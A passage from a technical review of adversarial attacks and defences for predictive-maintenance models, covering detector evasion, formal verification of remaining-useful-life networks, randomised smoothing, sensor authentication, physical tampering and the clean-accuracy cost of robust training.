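As with quantisation alone, the readings that do change level move further, so the attack may be no weaker overall. Rounding can also hide the gradient from the attack used to generate training examples. Those examples would then be too mild, and the network would keep its accuracy on clean data without becoming much more resistant to a competent attacker.

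### An attacker who aims at the whole system

Critics object that every added component is another thing to attack. Someone who knows the detector can search for a perturbation δ that misleads the model and looks normal at the same time:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − λ · s(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding it. Local outlier factor has no convenient gradient, but an attacker can train a smooth substitute for it. Setting the alarm threshold then becomes a game against someone who tries to stay just below it. *DODEM* itself cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed ten detection methods. The same approach works against an ensemble, where the attacker follows the gradient of the combined prediction.

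Image research shows how misleading a test can be when it leaves out part of the defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined a 2021 method by Chen and colleagues that corrects a network's internal signals as it runs. Under attacks computed on the underlying network alone, accuracy was 34.5% with the defence and 0% without it. Chen and colleagues had claimed only 11%, and further evaluation invalidated even that figure. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a similar problem with an ensemble trained so that its members would give different outputs. The ensemble had done well against FGSM, BIM and PGD, but later researchers ran the attacks for more iterations and found it less robust than its designers had thought.

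Supporters reply that a joint attack is harder. A perturbation that has to mislead several models and also satisfy a detector has fewer possible directions, as in the linear example, where full knowledge of four independent models gave the attacker only 0.31 instead of 0.83. *ATHENA* (2020) concludes that an ensemble needs a diverse set of weak defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) creates this diversity by penalising members during training when their gradients point the same way. Combining this with adversarial training gave higher accuracy under attack than either method alone. The reply is sound only if the models have different weaknesses, and the FD002 results suggest that RUL networks trained in the ordinary way do not.

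A switch also sends any attacked window that evades the detector to the weaker model. In the earlier example, an attacker who always evades the detector reduces accuracy to 25%, whereas the robust model alone would have kept it at 75%. An operator who fears such an attacker could run the robust model all the time and use the detector only to raise alarms. This would lower clean accuracy by five percentage points, but evading the detector would no longer make the predictions worse.

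## The case for proving bounds on the model's error

The evidence for training, cleaning, detection and ensembles comes from attacking the defended model and measuring how wrong it gets. This shows only that the attacks tried have failed. As the Tennessee Eastman benchmark showed, DeepFool can succeed where PGD often fails, and an attack that nobody tried might do more damage still. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, want a result that does not depend on anyone's skill as an attacker. For an RUL model f and a window x, they try to prove that

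|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ B for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst shift in the prediction, and a proof gives an upper bound. If the best known attack moves a prediction by 9 cycles and a proof gives B = 14, the true worst case is between 9 and 14 cycles. A planner who schedules the repair 14 cycles early has allowed for every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. For a classifier, the corresponding proof shows that the chosen diagnosis keeps the highest score under every attack within the budget.

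A verifier passes the whole set of allowed windows through the network at once, because testing them one at a time is infeasible. A C-MAPSS window with 14 sensors and 30 cycles contains 420 numbers, and trying every combination of just their highest and lowest allowed values would take 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶, predictions.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. If each input i has centre cᵢ and can move by rᵢ in either direction, a weighted sum with weights wᵢ and constant b lies within

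Σ wᵢcᵢ + b ± Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ.

This is exact for a linear model and gives the same shift as before, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most convolutional networks follow each weighted sum with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The verifier applies the ReLU to both limits.

Take a tiny RUL network with two sensor readings, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and a budget of 0.1:

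z₁ = x₁ − x₂

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.4

RUL = 50 + 40 · ReLU(z₁) − 30 · ReLU(z₂)

Without an attack, z₁ is 0.5, z₂ is 0.1 and the prediction is 67 cycles. With an attack within the budget, z₁ can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and z₂ from −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLU leaves the range of z₁ unchanged and raises the lower limit of z₂ to 0. The prediction therefore cannot fall below 50 + 40 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.3 = 53 cycles or rise above 50 + 40 × 0.7 − 30 × 0 = 78 cycles.

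The true range is narrower, from 59 to 75. The attacker could reach 53 only by setting x₁ to 0.9, to make z₁ small, and to 1.1, to make z₂ large, at the same time. Interval bounds allow this because they record the limits of z₁ and z₂ but not that both depend on the same readings.

The error compounds with depth. Suppose one layer computes the sum and difference of two readings, and the next recovers the readings by halving the sum and difference of those results. If each reading can move by 0.1, the sum and difference can each move by 0.2. The next layer's intervals are then also ±0.2, although the true range is still ±0.1. Ten such pairs of layers return the original readings but make the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

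### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the set of outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs. One way to keep the relationships between readings is to describe the set as a star:

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the α's satisfy a list of linear constraints.

In the small example, α₁ and α₂ are the attacker's changes to the two readings, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The verifier stores z₁ as 0.5 + α₁ − α₂ instead of as a pair of limits. A linear layer maps one star exactly to another, so the sums and differences above would cancel correctly.

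A ReLU complicates the calculation only when its input could be either positive or negative, as with z₂. The verifier can then enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle by representing the output as a new variable h, with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z₂ and h ≤ 0.75 (z₂ + 0.1). The lowest and highest RUL that satisfy all the constraints are 57.5 and 75 cycles, which is close to the true range. To get the exact range, the verifier can treat z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 as separate cases, each of them linear.

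With k uncertain ReLUs there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. A larger ε makes more of them uncertain, so proofs get slower. Branch and bound limits the work by splitting a case only when its bounds are too loose to decide it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in this annual contest combine branch and bound with linear bounds, computed on graphics processors.

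### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether, so it works for networks of any size or type. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, repeats this many times, and takes the most frequent diagnosis. If the network gives that diagnosis with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

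R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority diagnosis. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99), for example, is 2.33.

As in diffusion purification, the noise hides an attack δ because the noisy versions of the clean and attacked windows overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the diagnosis falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. The operator has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. For example, if 1,000 samples all agree, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence.

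This guarantee requires more noise when the window has more readings. An attack that shifts all 1,664 readings of a Tennessee Eastman window by 0.03 standard deviations has a length of 1.22. With p = 0.99, σ must then be at least 0.53, so the network must give the same diagnosis 99% of the time when every reading carries noise of about half a standard deviation. The largest undefended network of Pozdnyakov and colleagues was right only half the time under random shifts of 0.3. It would first need retraining on very noisy data, and faint faults might still be unrecognisable at that noise level.

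For RUL, the operator can use the median of the noisy predictions instead of a vote, which makes little sense when two predictions are hardly ever equal. An attack of length ‖δ‖ cannot move the median beyond the percentiles Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ) of the original noisy predictions. When ‖δ‖ equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If they are 44 and 57 cycles, the median under attack stays in that range. The average has a similar bound, but a much looser one if the operator knows only the average and the allowed range. For predictions capped at 0 and 125 with an average of 60, the same attack could move the average anywhere from 18 to 104.

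### Proofs for a battery and a jet engine

There is little evidence from maintenance models, and the main studies verify the network directly instead of smoothing it. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) uses star sets to check two CNNs. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five inputs, and the other estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of a C-MAPSS engine from 17. Each was checked on 100 consecutive windows of 30 time steps, and the C-MAPSS windows all came from one engine. A proof succeeded if every reachable output was within 5% of the true charge, or within 10 cycles of the true RUL.

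They measured noise as a percentage of a reading's mean. For the battery, the levels in the table are 1%, 2.5% and 5%. For the engine, they are 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% in the paper's text but 1%, 2.5% and 5% in its results.

| Network | Inputs that can change | Windows proved, of 100 (low / middle / high noise) | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | One, at the last step | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 |
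| Battery | One, at all steps | 100 / 100 / 100 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Battery | All five, at the last step | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Battery | All five, at all steps | 100 / 0 / 0 | 36 / 59 / 92 |
| Engine | One, at the last step | 13 / 13 / 13 | 1.1 / 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Engine | One, at all steps | 13 / 12 / 8 | 33 / 62 / 108 |
| Engine | All 17, at the last step | 13 / 13 / 13 | 9.7 / 10.3 / 11.2 |

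The battery's result fell from 100 to 0 even though the reachable range had only just exceeded the tolerance. At 2.5% noise, about 74% of the range still lay within the tolerance on average. The star method also overestimates the range, so a failed proof does not show that a damaging attack exists.

The engine result reflects the network's accuracy more than its robustness. When only the last step could change, 13 windows passed, and the reachable ranges of the other 87 lay entirely outside the tolerance. Since each range includes the prediction for the untouched window, the network was already wrong by more than 10 cycles on those 87. The proof succeeded for all 13 windows the network predicted well when one input could change at the last step, and for 8 of them when that input could change throughout the window at the highest noise level.

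Pal and colleagues left out the engine results that matter most for security, those for changes to all 17 inputs at all 30 steps, because they required too much computation. They also argue that noise would rarely affect every sensor for so long, which is reasonable for faulty sensors. But an attacker on the aircraft's data bus would change every input at every step, and the usual definition of ε describes this case.

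They also fitted a straight line through successive bounds to check that the predicted life falls over time. The line can slope downward even if the prediction rises at some steps, so this check doesn't prove monotonicity.

### The aircraft benchmark

Aircraft manufacturers have a particular reason to want proofs, because they need approval for safety-critical software. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that certification bodies now recommend formal methods as one way to comply. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. They applied formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to a network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of bearings in airborne equipment for maintenance on the ground. They concluded that these methods can provide evidence of stability,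 robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better.

Collins also made its networks a public benchmark in the verification competition. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe three CNNs with 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. The 2026 edition gives their size as 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, with 400 to 800 inputs, and sets 62 problems of three kinds:

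- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Monotonicity helps defend against attackers. A monotonic network never predicts a longer life when the signs of wear increase. Gradient attacks often work by moving readings in directions unrelated to wear, and monotonicity leaves the attacker fewer such directions to use.

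Current tools solve these problems quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that a typical proof on this benchmark took about 1.5 seconds with the fastest tool and up to 47 seconds with the slowest. The 2026 rules allow an average of almost six minutes per problem. Network size is therefore a smaller obstacle here than in image recognition, at least for CNNs. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs are harder to verify because they multiply signals together and repeat the calculation at every time step, which loosens the bounds much as extra layers do.

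But the robustness problems cover sparse changes, since sixteen inputs are at most 4% of a window. In a linear model with equal weights, changing 16 of 400 inputs by 0.4 moves the output no further than changing all 400 by 0.016. Such sparse changes resemble a few badly faulty sensor readings more than a coordinated attack. In slides about the joint project, Cofer (2023) likewise uses "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions, which is a different concern from deliberate tampering.

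The proofs are also local. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each requirement on all possible inputs with the same requirement on inputs near the windows of a test set. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which computes bounds on the output, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They did not assess how well the test windows represent other possible inputs, which they left to future work.

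An operator could get around this by verifying each window as it arrives. If an attacker has changed a window by at most ε, the genuine window lies within ε of the one received. A proof that every window in that range gives an RUL within B cycles of the received window's prediction therefore covers the genuine window too. This would be practical at a few seconds per proof, although proofs would take longer if the attacker could change every reading than they do for the sparse changes in the benchmark.

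### A guarantee built into a fault detector

Some networks are designed to guarantee a limit on how far a change in the input can move the output. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of such recurrent networks to detect faulty sensors. Each network is trained only on fault-free data and is sensitive to one sensor but insensitive to faults in the others, so the pattern of responses shows which sensor has failed. The paper's guarantee concerns the detection of sensor faults and does not bound how far an attacker could shift a diagnosis of the machine itself, though such a detector could make it harder to falsify one sensor unnoticed.

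### The price of a provable model

Ordinary training often produces networks whose bounds are too loose to be useful. Researchers can instead train on the bounds, replacing the inner maximum in adversarial training with the worst loss that the intervals allow. This penalises errors that cannot occur. If the true remaining life in the two-sensor example is 65 cycles, the worst squared error an attacker can cause is 100, but the interval of 53 to 78 allows an error of 169. Training narrows this gap by making the network less sensitive to its inputs, which reduces accuracy on clean data.

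Müller and colleagues report that, for image classifiers, training purely on bounds gave low accuracy, while purely adversarial training gave models that the tools could not verify. The benchmark's designers therefore mixed the two losses. One of the resulting networks classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and 40.4% under PGD, and a simple verifier proved 29.1% correct for changes of up to one brightness level in 255. The other 11.3% withstood the attack, but the verifier could not prove them correct.

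Better verifiers narrow that gap, but slowly. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The problems involved six image networks trained to be provable.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. They want future tools to output proofs that an independent program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and the deployed network uses finite precision.

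A proof of stability does not show that the prediction is right, since a model that always makes the same prediction is perfectly stable. The proof also covers only the input changes it specifies. For example, a guarantee for ε = 0.05 does not limit the error when an intruder replays an old recording.

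## The case for protecting the sensors and the data path

Robustness to small changes also fails to stop attacks other than replay. Supporters of protecting the data path point out that an attacker who can rewrite all 1,664 numbers in a window already controls the connection between the machine and the model. That attacker could instead replace the prediction or delete the work order, and a robust model would prevent neither. An operator should therefore spend money on keeping attackers out and checking that the readings make physical sense before spending any on the model.

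*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also argues, from experience with deployed systems, that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples and that it is unclear how the research literature's threat model applies to real deployments. Practitioners seem to agree. Those in a study by Kumar and colleagues, cited in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), worried most about model theft and about poisoning, which means falsifying the training data.

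### What authentication can and cannot do

With authentication, each sensor shares a secret key with the receiver and sends a short tag with every reading:

tag = MAC(key, sensor number, counter, reading).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The sensor uses it to compute a tag from each reading and a counter, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the reading if it doesn't match the one sent. A change of any size fails this check, so the defence doesn't depend on a limit ε on how much the attacker alters the reading. The counter goes up with every reading, so a replayed recording fails too. Genuine readings pass through unaltered, so the model's clean accuracy stays the same. Segmentation adds further protection by dividing the plant's network so that someone who breaks into an office computer cannot reach the sensors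 from there.

Old equipment is the main obstacle to protecting the sensors and the data path. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, point out that new security features have to work with decades-old devices that support neither authentication nor encryption. They accept that fully authenticated signals would stop tampering at the process level, but say they would hinder normal operation. That burden grows with the number of sensors, and Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, mention a jet engine with more than 5,000.

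A valid tag also proves only that the reading hasn't changed since the sensor signed it. A technician who moves the sensor, a supplier whose software falsifies readings before the sensor signs them, or anyone who steals the keys can produce false data with valid tags. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) argues that the physical layer needs its own protection because a breach of the cryptographic and communication layers leaves the whole physical layer open to manipulation. Defenders can use the same argument to justify making the model itself robust.

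### How realistic the usual attacker is

Most of the experiments so far let the attacker change every sensor at every time step. In the linear model with 1,664 equal weights, that attacker moves the output by 0.83 at ε = 0.05. An attacker who controls three of the 52 sensors can change only 96 of the 1,664 readings and moves the output by 0.048. To match the full attack, they would have to shift each of those readings by almost 0.9 standard deviations. An attacker who controls all 52 sensors but has just gained access can change only one of the 32 time steps and moves the output by 0.026. Real networks rely more on some sensors than others, so an attacker who controlled the three most influential sensors would do more damage than in the linear model.

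The sliding window also makes the attack harder, because successive windows of 30 cycles share 29 rows of readings. FGSM, applied to each window separately, may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. Someone who tampers with a sensor or a cable can send each reading only once, so this version of the attack requires editing the stored data before every prediction. A program that checks whether the shared rows are identical would expose these edits, and it needs no threshold and would hardly ever raise a false alarm.

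Another assumption is that the attacker knows the model's gradients. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi considers complete knowledge of the system unrealistic, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An operator estimating today's risk can count on some secrecy, but a researcher testing a defence should not, because secrets leak, insiders already know them, and a vendor that sells the same model to many plants may also sell it to an attacker.

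### Attacking a bearing classifier without seeing it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, measured how much protection secrecy gives a bearing-diagnosis model. They assumed that the model sits on a well-protected server and that the attacker can reach only the less secure devices that forward the vibration signal. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model and transfers the attack to the real one.

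Kim and colleagues trained five types of network on the Case Western data, using 8,168 signals of 2,048 samples each. They tested their attack on all 20 pairings of substitute and target, with ε = 0.1 on signals scaled from −1 to 1. The attack adds a term to the usual loss based on the spectrogram, which shows how a signal's energy at each frequency changes over time. The term favors changes that make the spectrogram less like the original's and more like that of a signal from another class. The target networks read the raw waveform rather than a spectrogram, but damaged bearings produce characteristic frequencies that any accurate classifier probably depends on. Changes to those frequencies should therefore transfer better than changes that exploit the quirks of one network.

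They compared this attack with FGSM, PGD and two transfer methods from other fields, TIFGSM and NIA. They also repeated the test on a laboratory rig of their own with three bearings. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Data | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | NIA | Spectrogram-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 24 | 22 | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| Own test rig | 28 | 32 | 8 | 33 | 38 |

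The new attack clearly beats the others on the Case Western data, so earlier transfer tests had made these classifiers look safer than they are. Its advantage over NIA shrinks to five points on the rig. Almost all the gain comes from the spectral term. Combining spectrograms of two resolutions, the "ensemble" of the title, added about one point over the best single resolution. The TIFGSM results are suspect because they equal PGD's in all 20 pairings on the Case Western data but differ widely from PGD's on the rig.

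Keeping the model secret still made a large difference. The WDCNN lost 28 or 29 points on the Case Western data with every substitute the attacker used. In Chen and Yan's white-box tests, PGD misled the same type of network 99.9% of the time, although the perturbation budgets were not matched. The attack's success can also depend heavily on the choice of substitute. On the rig, the other models lost between 3 and 17 points to attacks from a plain multilayer network, while the LSTM lost 88 points to attacks from a temporal convolutional network.

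The attacker in these tests had the advantage of a substitute model trained on the same dataset as the target, and could alter every sample of the signal. Kim and colleagues leave testing attackers with restricted access to training data for future work. They also don't report how many successful attacks hid a fault and how many raised a false alarm, so it is unclear how often the attack would have kept a damaged bearing in service.

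### Budgets compared with sensor errors

A realistic perturbation budget should take into account the errors that sensors normally make. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of jamming detection in industrial wireless networks, sets its largest ε at the natural variability of the radio channel, because the defender could distinguish a larger change from ordinary variation.

In the FD001 subset of C-MAPSS, the temperature at the outlet of the low-pressure compressor varies by only about 3.3 degrees Rankine over the lives of all the engines, around a mean of 643 (84 °C). If normalisation maps this range onto 0 to 1, then ε = 0.3 is one degree Rankine, or 0.55 °C. IEC 60751, the international standard for platinum thermometers, allows class B sensors an error of 0.3 °C plus 0.5% of the temperature in Celsius, or 0.72 °C at this mean. By the same test, then, an attack that fakes or hides a change of almost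 a third of the temperature's whole range is smaller than the permitted error of an ordinary industrial thermometer.

An aircraft engine may well have better sensors than that. Still, a check against absolute limits would not detect such a change, so the operator would have to compare each sensor with its own history. Calibration error stays roughly constant, so the start of an attack could show up as a change from earlier readings. Operators also have a reason to want a less sensitive model even if they don't expect an attack, because replacing a thermometer could shift the reading by as much.

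Perturbations of the usual size seem easier to notice in vibration data. A vibration signal scaled from −1 to 1, with a peak four times its root mean square (RMS), has an RMS of 0.25. Shifting every sample by 0.1, as Kim and colleagues did in their experiments, therefore adds a disturbance 40% as large as the signal. An accelerometer's sensitivity can easily be off by several per cent, but that error scales the whole waveform evenly and adds no comparable disturbance. On the Tennessee Eastman data, by contrast, a shift of ε = 0.03 would be invisible in a plot of any single sensor.

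### Attacks on a few sensors

Mode and colleagues restricted the attacker to three of the 21 engine sensors in FD001, two temperatures and one pressure, because they considered this more practical than controlling all of them. The attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model. It raises the three readings slightly, either by a constant 0.02% or by a random amount between 0.01% and 0.05%, from cycle 130 onwards. It lasts either 20 cycles or until the engine fails. The RMSEs, in cycles, were:

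| Model | No attack | 20 cycles, constant | 20 cycles, random | To failure, constant | To failure, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.50 | 31.46 | 46.91 | 85.07 | 139.15 |
| GRU | 5.36 | 17.64 | 19.30 | 35.38 | 43.80 |

The random version probably does more harm because it is larger on average, at about 0.03%. For one engine, the attack made the GRU's estimate jump to around 200 cycles when fewer than 100 remained. The CNN's estimate jumped so far that an operator would probably suspect a fault in the engine or the model, as Mode and colleagues concede. After a 20-cycle attack on this engine, the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover, because the false readings stayed in the window.

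These errors are hard to reconcile with the stated size of the changes. A rise of 0.02% in the compressor temperature is 0.13 degrees Rankine, or 4% of that sensor's range. In later experiments by the same group, FGSM changed every sensor by up to 30% of its range, in the most damaging direction it could find, and raised a GRU's RMSE only to 11.22. A far smaller change to three sensors should not produce an RMSE of 35.38. The most likely explanation is that the percentages are fractions, so that 0.02 means 2%. The compressor temperature would then rise by almost 13 degrees, about four times its range in the data. The readings would stay within the limits on the sensor's data sheet, the only check that Mode and colleagues assume, but anyone who plotted them would see the change. The experiment shows that altering three sensors can ruin a prediction, but probably not that this can be done unnoticed.

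Mode and colleagues also address the objection that someone with access to an aircraft's data bus would attack navigation or landing systems instead. They reply that the defences are more likely to catch a direct attack, whereas altered maintenance data stay within the accepted range and cause damage later. This is plausible for a patient saboteur, but such attackers are much rarer than those who want quick disruption or a ransom.

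### Checking whether the sensors agree

An operator can test whether readings are plausible together, even if each is plausible alone. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) predicts each sensor from all the others and raises an alarm when the difference is too large:

|xᵢ − gᵢ(all other sensors)| > τᵢ,

where gᵢ is the prediction for sensor i and τᵢ its threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one leaves the attacker more room, so the paper treats the choice as a game in which the attacker moves second. Unlike the novelty detectors discussed earlier, this check points to the sensor that disagrees.

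Suppose the predictions are typically off by 0.2 standard deviations and the alarm threshold is 0.6. The attacker in the linear example who controls three sensors needs shifts of almost 0.9 to do full damage, which the check would catch. With control of all 52 sensors, the attacker needs shifts of only 0.05, which the check would miss. Averaging the differences over 32 time steps would lower the threshold to about 0.11 if the errors are independent, but that is still too high to detect the 0.05 shifts. Cross-sensor checks therefore work best when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, and defending against small changes to every sensor still depends on the model or authentication.

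Some checks need no statistics. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes detectors that monitor logical rules about sensors and actuators. One such rule might be that no water flows through a closed valve. Vibration features also obey exact rules. The impulse factor is the peak divided by the mean absolute value, so it always equals the crest factor times the shape factor. A program could therefore reject most of the altered inputs in Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's bearing attack by checking whether this equality holds.

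Attackers can learn the rules too. *ConAML* (2020) considers an attacker who controls some of the sensors, can neither read nor change the rest, and must satisfy linear constraints on the readings. In its example, a main water meter must read more than the sum of two branch meters. If the main meter reads 10 and the branches read 5 and 4.5, an attacker who controls one branch can raise its reading by less than 0.5. *ConAML* notes that an attacker can often infer such constraints by watching the compromised sensors, and that approximate versions are good enough because real systems tolerate some noise.

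In tests by Erba and colleagues on water-distribution data, replaying old readings raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals, because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones. This is good evidence for consistency checks. But attacks that imitated the normal relationships between sensors evaded detection far better. On data from a testbed in Singapore, changing the readings of four of 82 sensors cut the share of anomalies that the detector caught from 68% to 12%.

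Studies also differ in which inputs they treat as physically possible. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacks models of a nuclear cooling system by replacing single values among 102 inputs, keeping each new value within the operating range. However, 100 of those inputs describe heat flux along a smooth sine curve. One altered point can lie within the range and still differ sharply from its neighbours, so a check on the curve's shape would catch it.

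### Tampering with the machine itself

Authentication and segmentation don't stop someone from physically tampering with a machine or its sensors. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied such tampering at a working synthetic-fibre factory in Greece. During scheduled production stops, they moved one fan's vibration sensor and made four changes to the fan's fastening, fit or balance, all of them reversible. Four neural networks then classified the fan as normal or as having a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller or a cracked support. Their inputs, taken once a minute, were four summaries of the vibration, along with the motor's speed, temperature and current.

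To score the networks, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues propose the Mean Confusion Impact Index (MCII):

MCII = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the share of windows from intervention i that the network assigns to class j, and n is the number of interventions. The index is therefore the average share of the most common answer. The most accurate network, a one-dimensional ResNet, scored 67.3% and the other three between 67.8% and 71.7%. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues read a high score as confident deception.

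The index does not measure deception, however, because it counts the most common answer against a network even when that answer is right. With the sensor out of position, the ResNet's most common answer was "normal" (50.4%), which is correct if the fan was otherwise sound. The failure was in the other half of the windows, most of which the network classified as a cracked support. When the researchers unbalanced the impeller, the network correctly diagnosed an unbalanced impeller 89.3% of the time, yet this is the highest value in the ResNet's average and counts most heavily against it. A network that spread its answers evenly over the four classes would get the best possible score, 25%.

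The defence keeps the ResNet's feature layers fixed and trains a light classifier on the features, with the interventions added as labelled classes. A random forest reached 96.53% accuracy and an MCII of 0.14%. LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, reached 96.30% and 0.90% with a model about a ninetieth of the size. The MCII of 0.14% is not directly comparable with the earlier 67.3%, because after retraining the index covers only windows from an intervention that the classifier assigns to a wrong fault class. Under the original formula, with the new classes included, a perfect classifier would score 100%.

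The test was also easy, because the same five interventions appear in training and testing and each took place during a single production stop. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the temperature or load on those days. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one motor, trained each classifier once, and needed labelled attack data that few plants have. Their results support the useful conclusion that a plant can teach a diagnosis system to recognise known mounting and assembly errors, but they do not show that it would recognise a new one.

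### Incidents and legal duties

The best-known attacks on industrial equipment did not need adversarial inputs. Stuxnet changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and, as Erba and colleagues recount, sent false sensor readings to hide it. It did not have to mislead a neural network with tiny changes, which fits the argument that attackers with this much access have simpler options. Official investigators blamed the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States on overgrown trees and failed alarm software, although Mode and colleagues cite it as a result of false data injection. Mode and colleagues say the same of the attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which the attackers took over the control systems and opened the circuit breakers. They also mention speculation about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which official investigators blamed on a faulty sensor reading and the design of the flight-control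 system. None of these cases involved adversarial inputs to a maintenance model, so they don't show how often such attacks happen.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. A maintenance model is covered only if it counts as high-risk, for instance as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water. Many models that only schedule repairs probably do not qualify. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

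## What robustness costs in accuracy on clean data

Defences that change the model or clean its input, unlike authentication, usually reduce accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking, and their supporters disagree about how much. Published losses range from zero to about one diagnosis in eight.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues made the most systematic measurements, testing a range of defences on the same data with the same attacks. Their multilayer network has about 3.5 million weights, their GRU 205,000 and their temporal convolutional network 152,000, but all three diagnosed about 90% of clean windows correctly.

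They then attacked each network at 20 budgets, up to ε = 0.3 standard deviations, using random noise, FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and FGSM transferred from a substitute model. They tested each network with no defence, with each of five defences (adversarial training, an autoencoder, quantisation, gradient regularisation and distillation), and with adversarial training and quantisation combined.

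Trying every setting on every network would have taken too long, so they tuned the defences on the temporal convolutional network, the fastest of the three to run. Its accuracy on clean data was:

| Defence | Setting | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | FGSM, range of ε up to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial training | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
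| Adversarial training | PGD, range of ε up to 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder | Network retrained on its output | 0.77 |
| Quantisation | 4 levels | 0.76 |
| Quantisation | 8 levels | 0.80 |
| Quantisation | 16 levels | 0.81 |
| Quantisation | 32 levels | 0.82 |
| Quantisation | 64 levels | 0.86 |
| Quantisation | 128 levels | 0.87 |
| Quantisation | 256 levels | 0.90 |
| Combination | FGSM, ε = 0.1, on 32 levels | 0.79 |
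| Combination | FGSM, ε = 0.1, on 256 levels | 0.89 |

Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider PGD training and the autoencoder the only defenses useful against all kinds of attack over a wide range of budgets. Each lowered accuracy on clean data by 13 percentage points, raising the share of wrong diagnoses from 10% to 23%.

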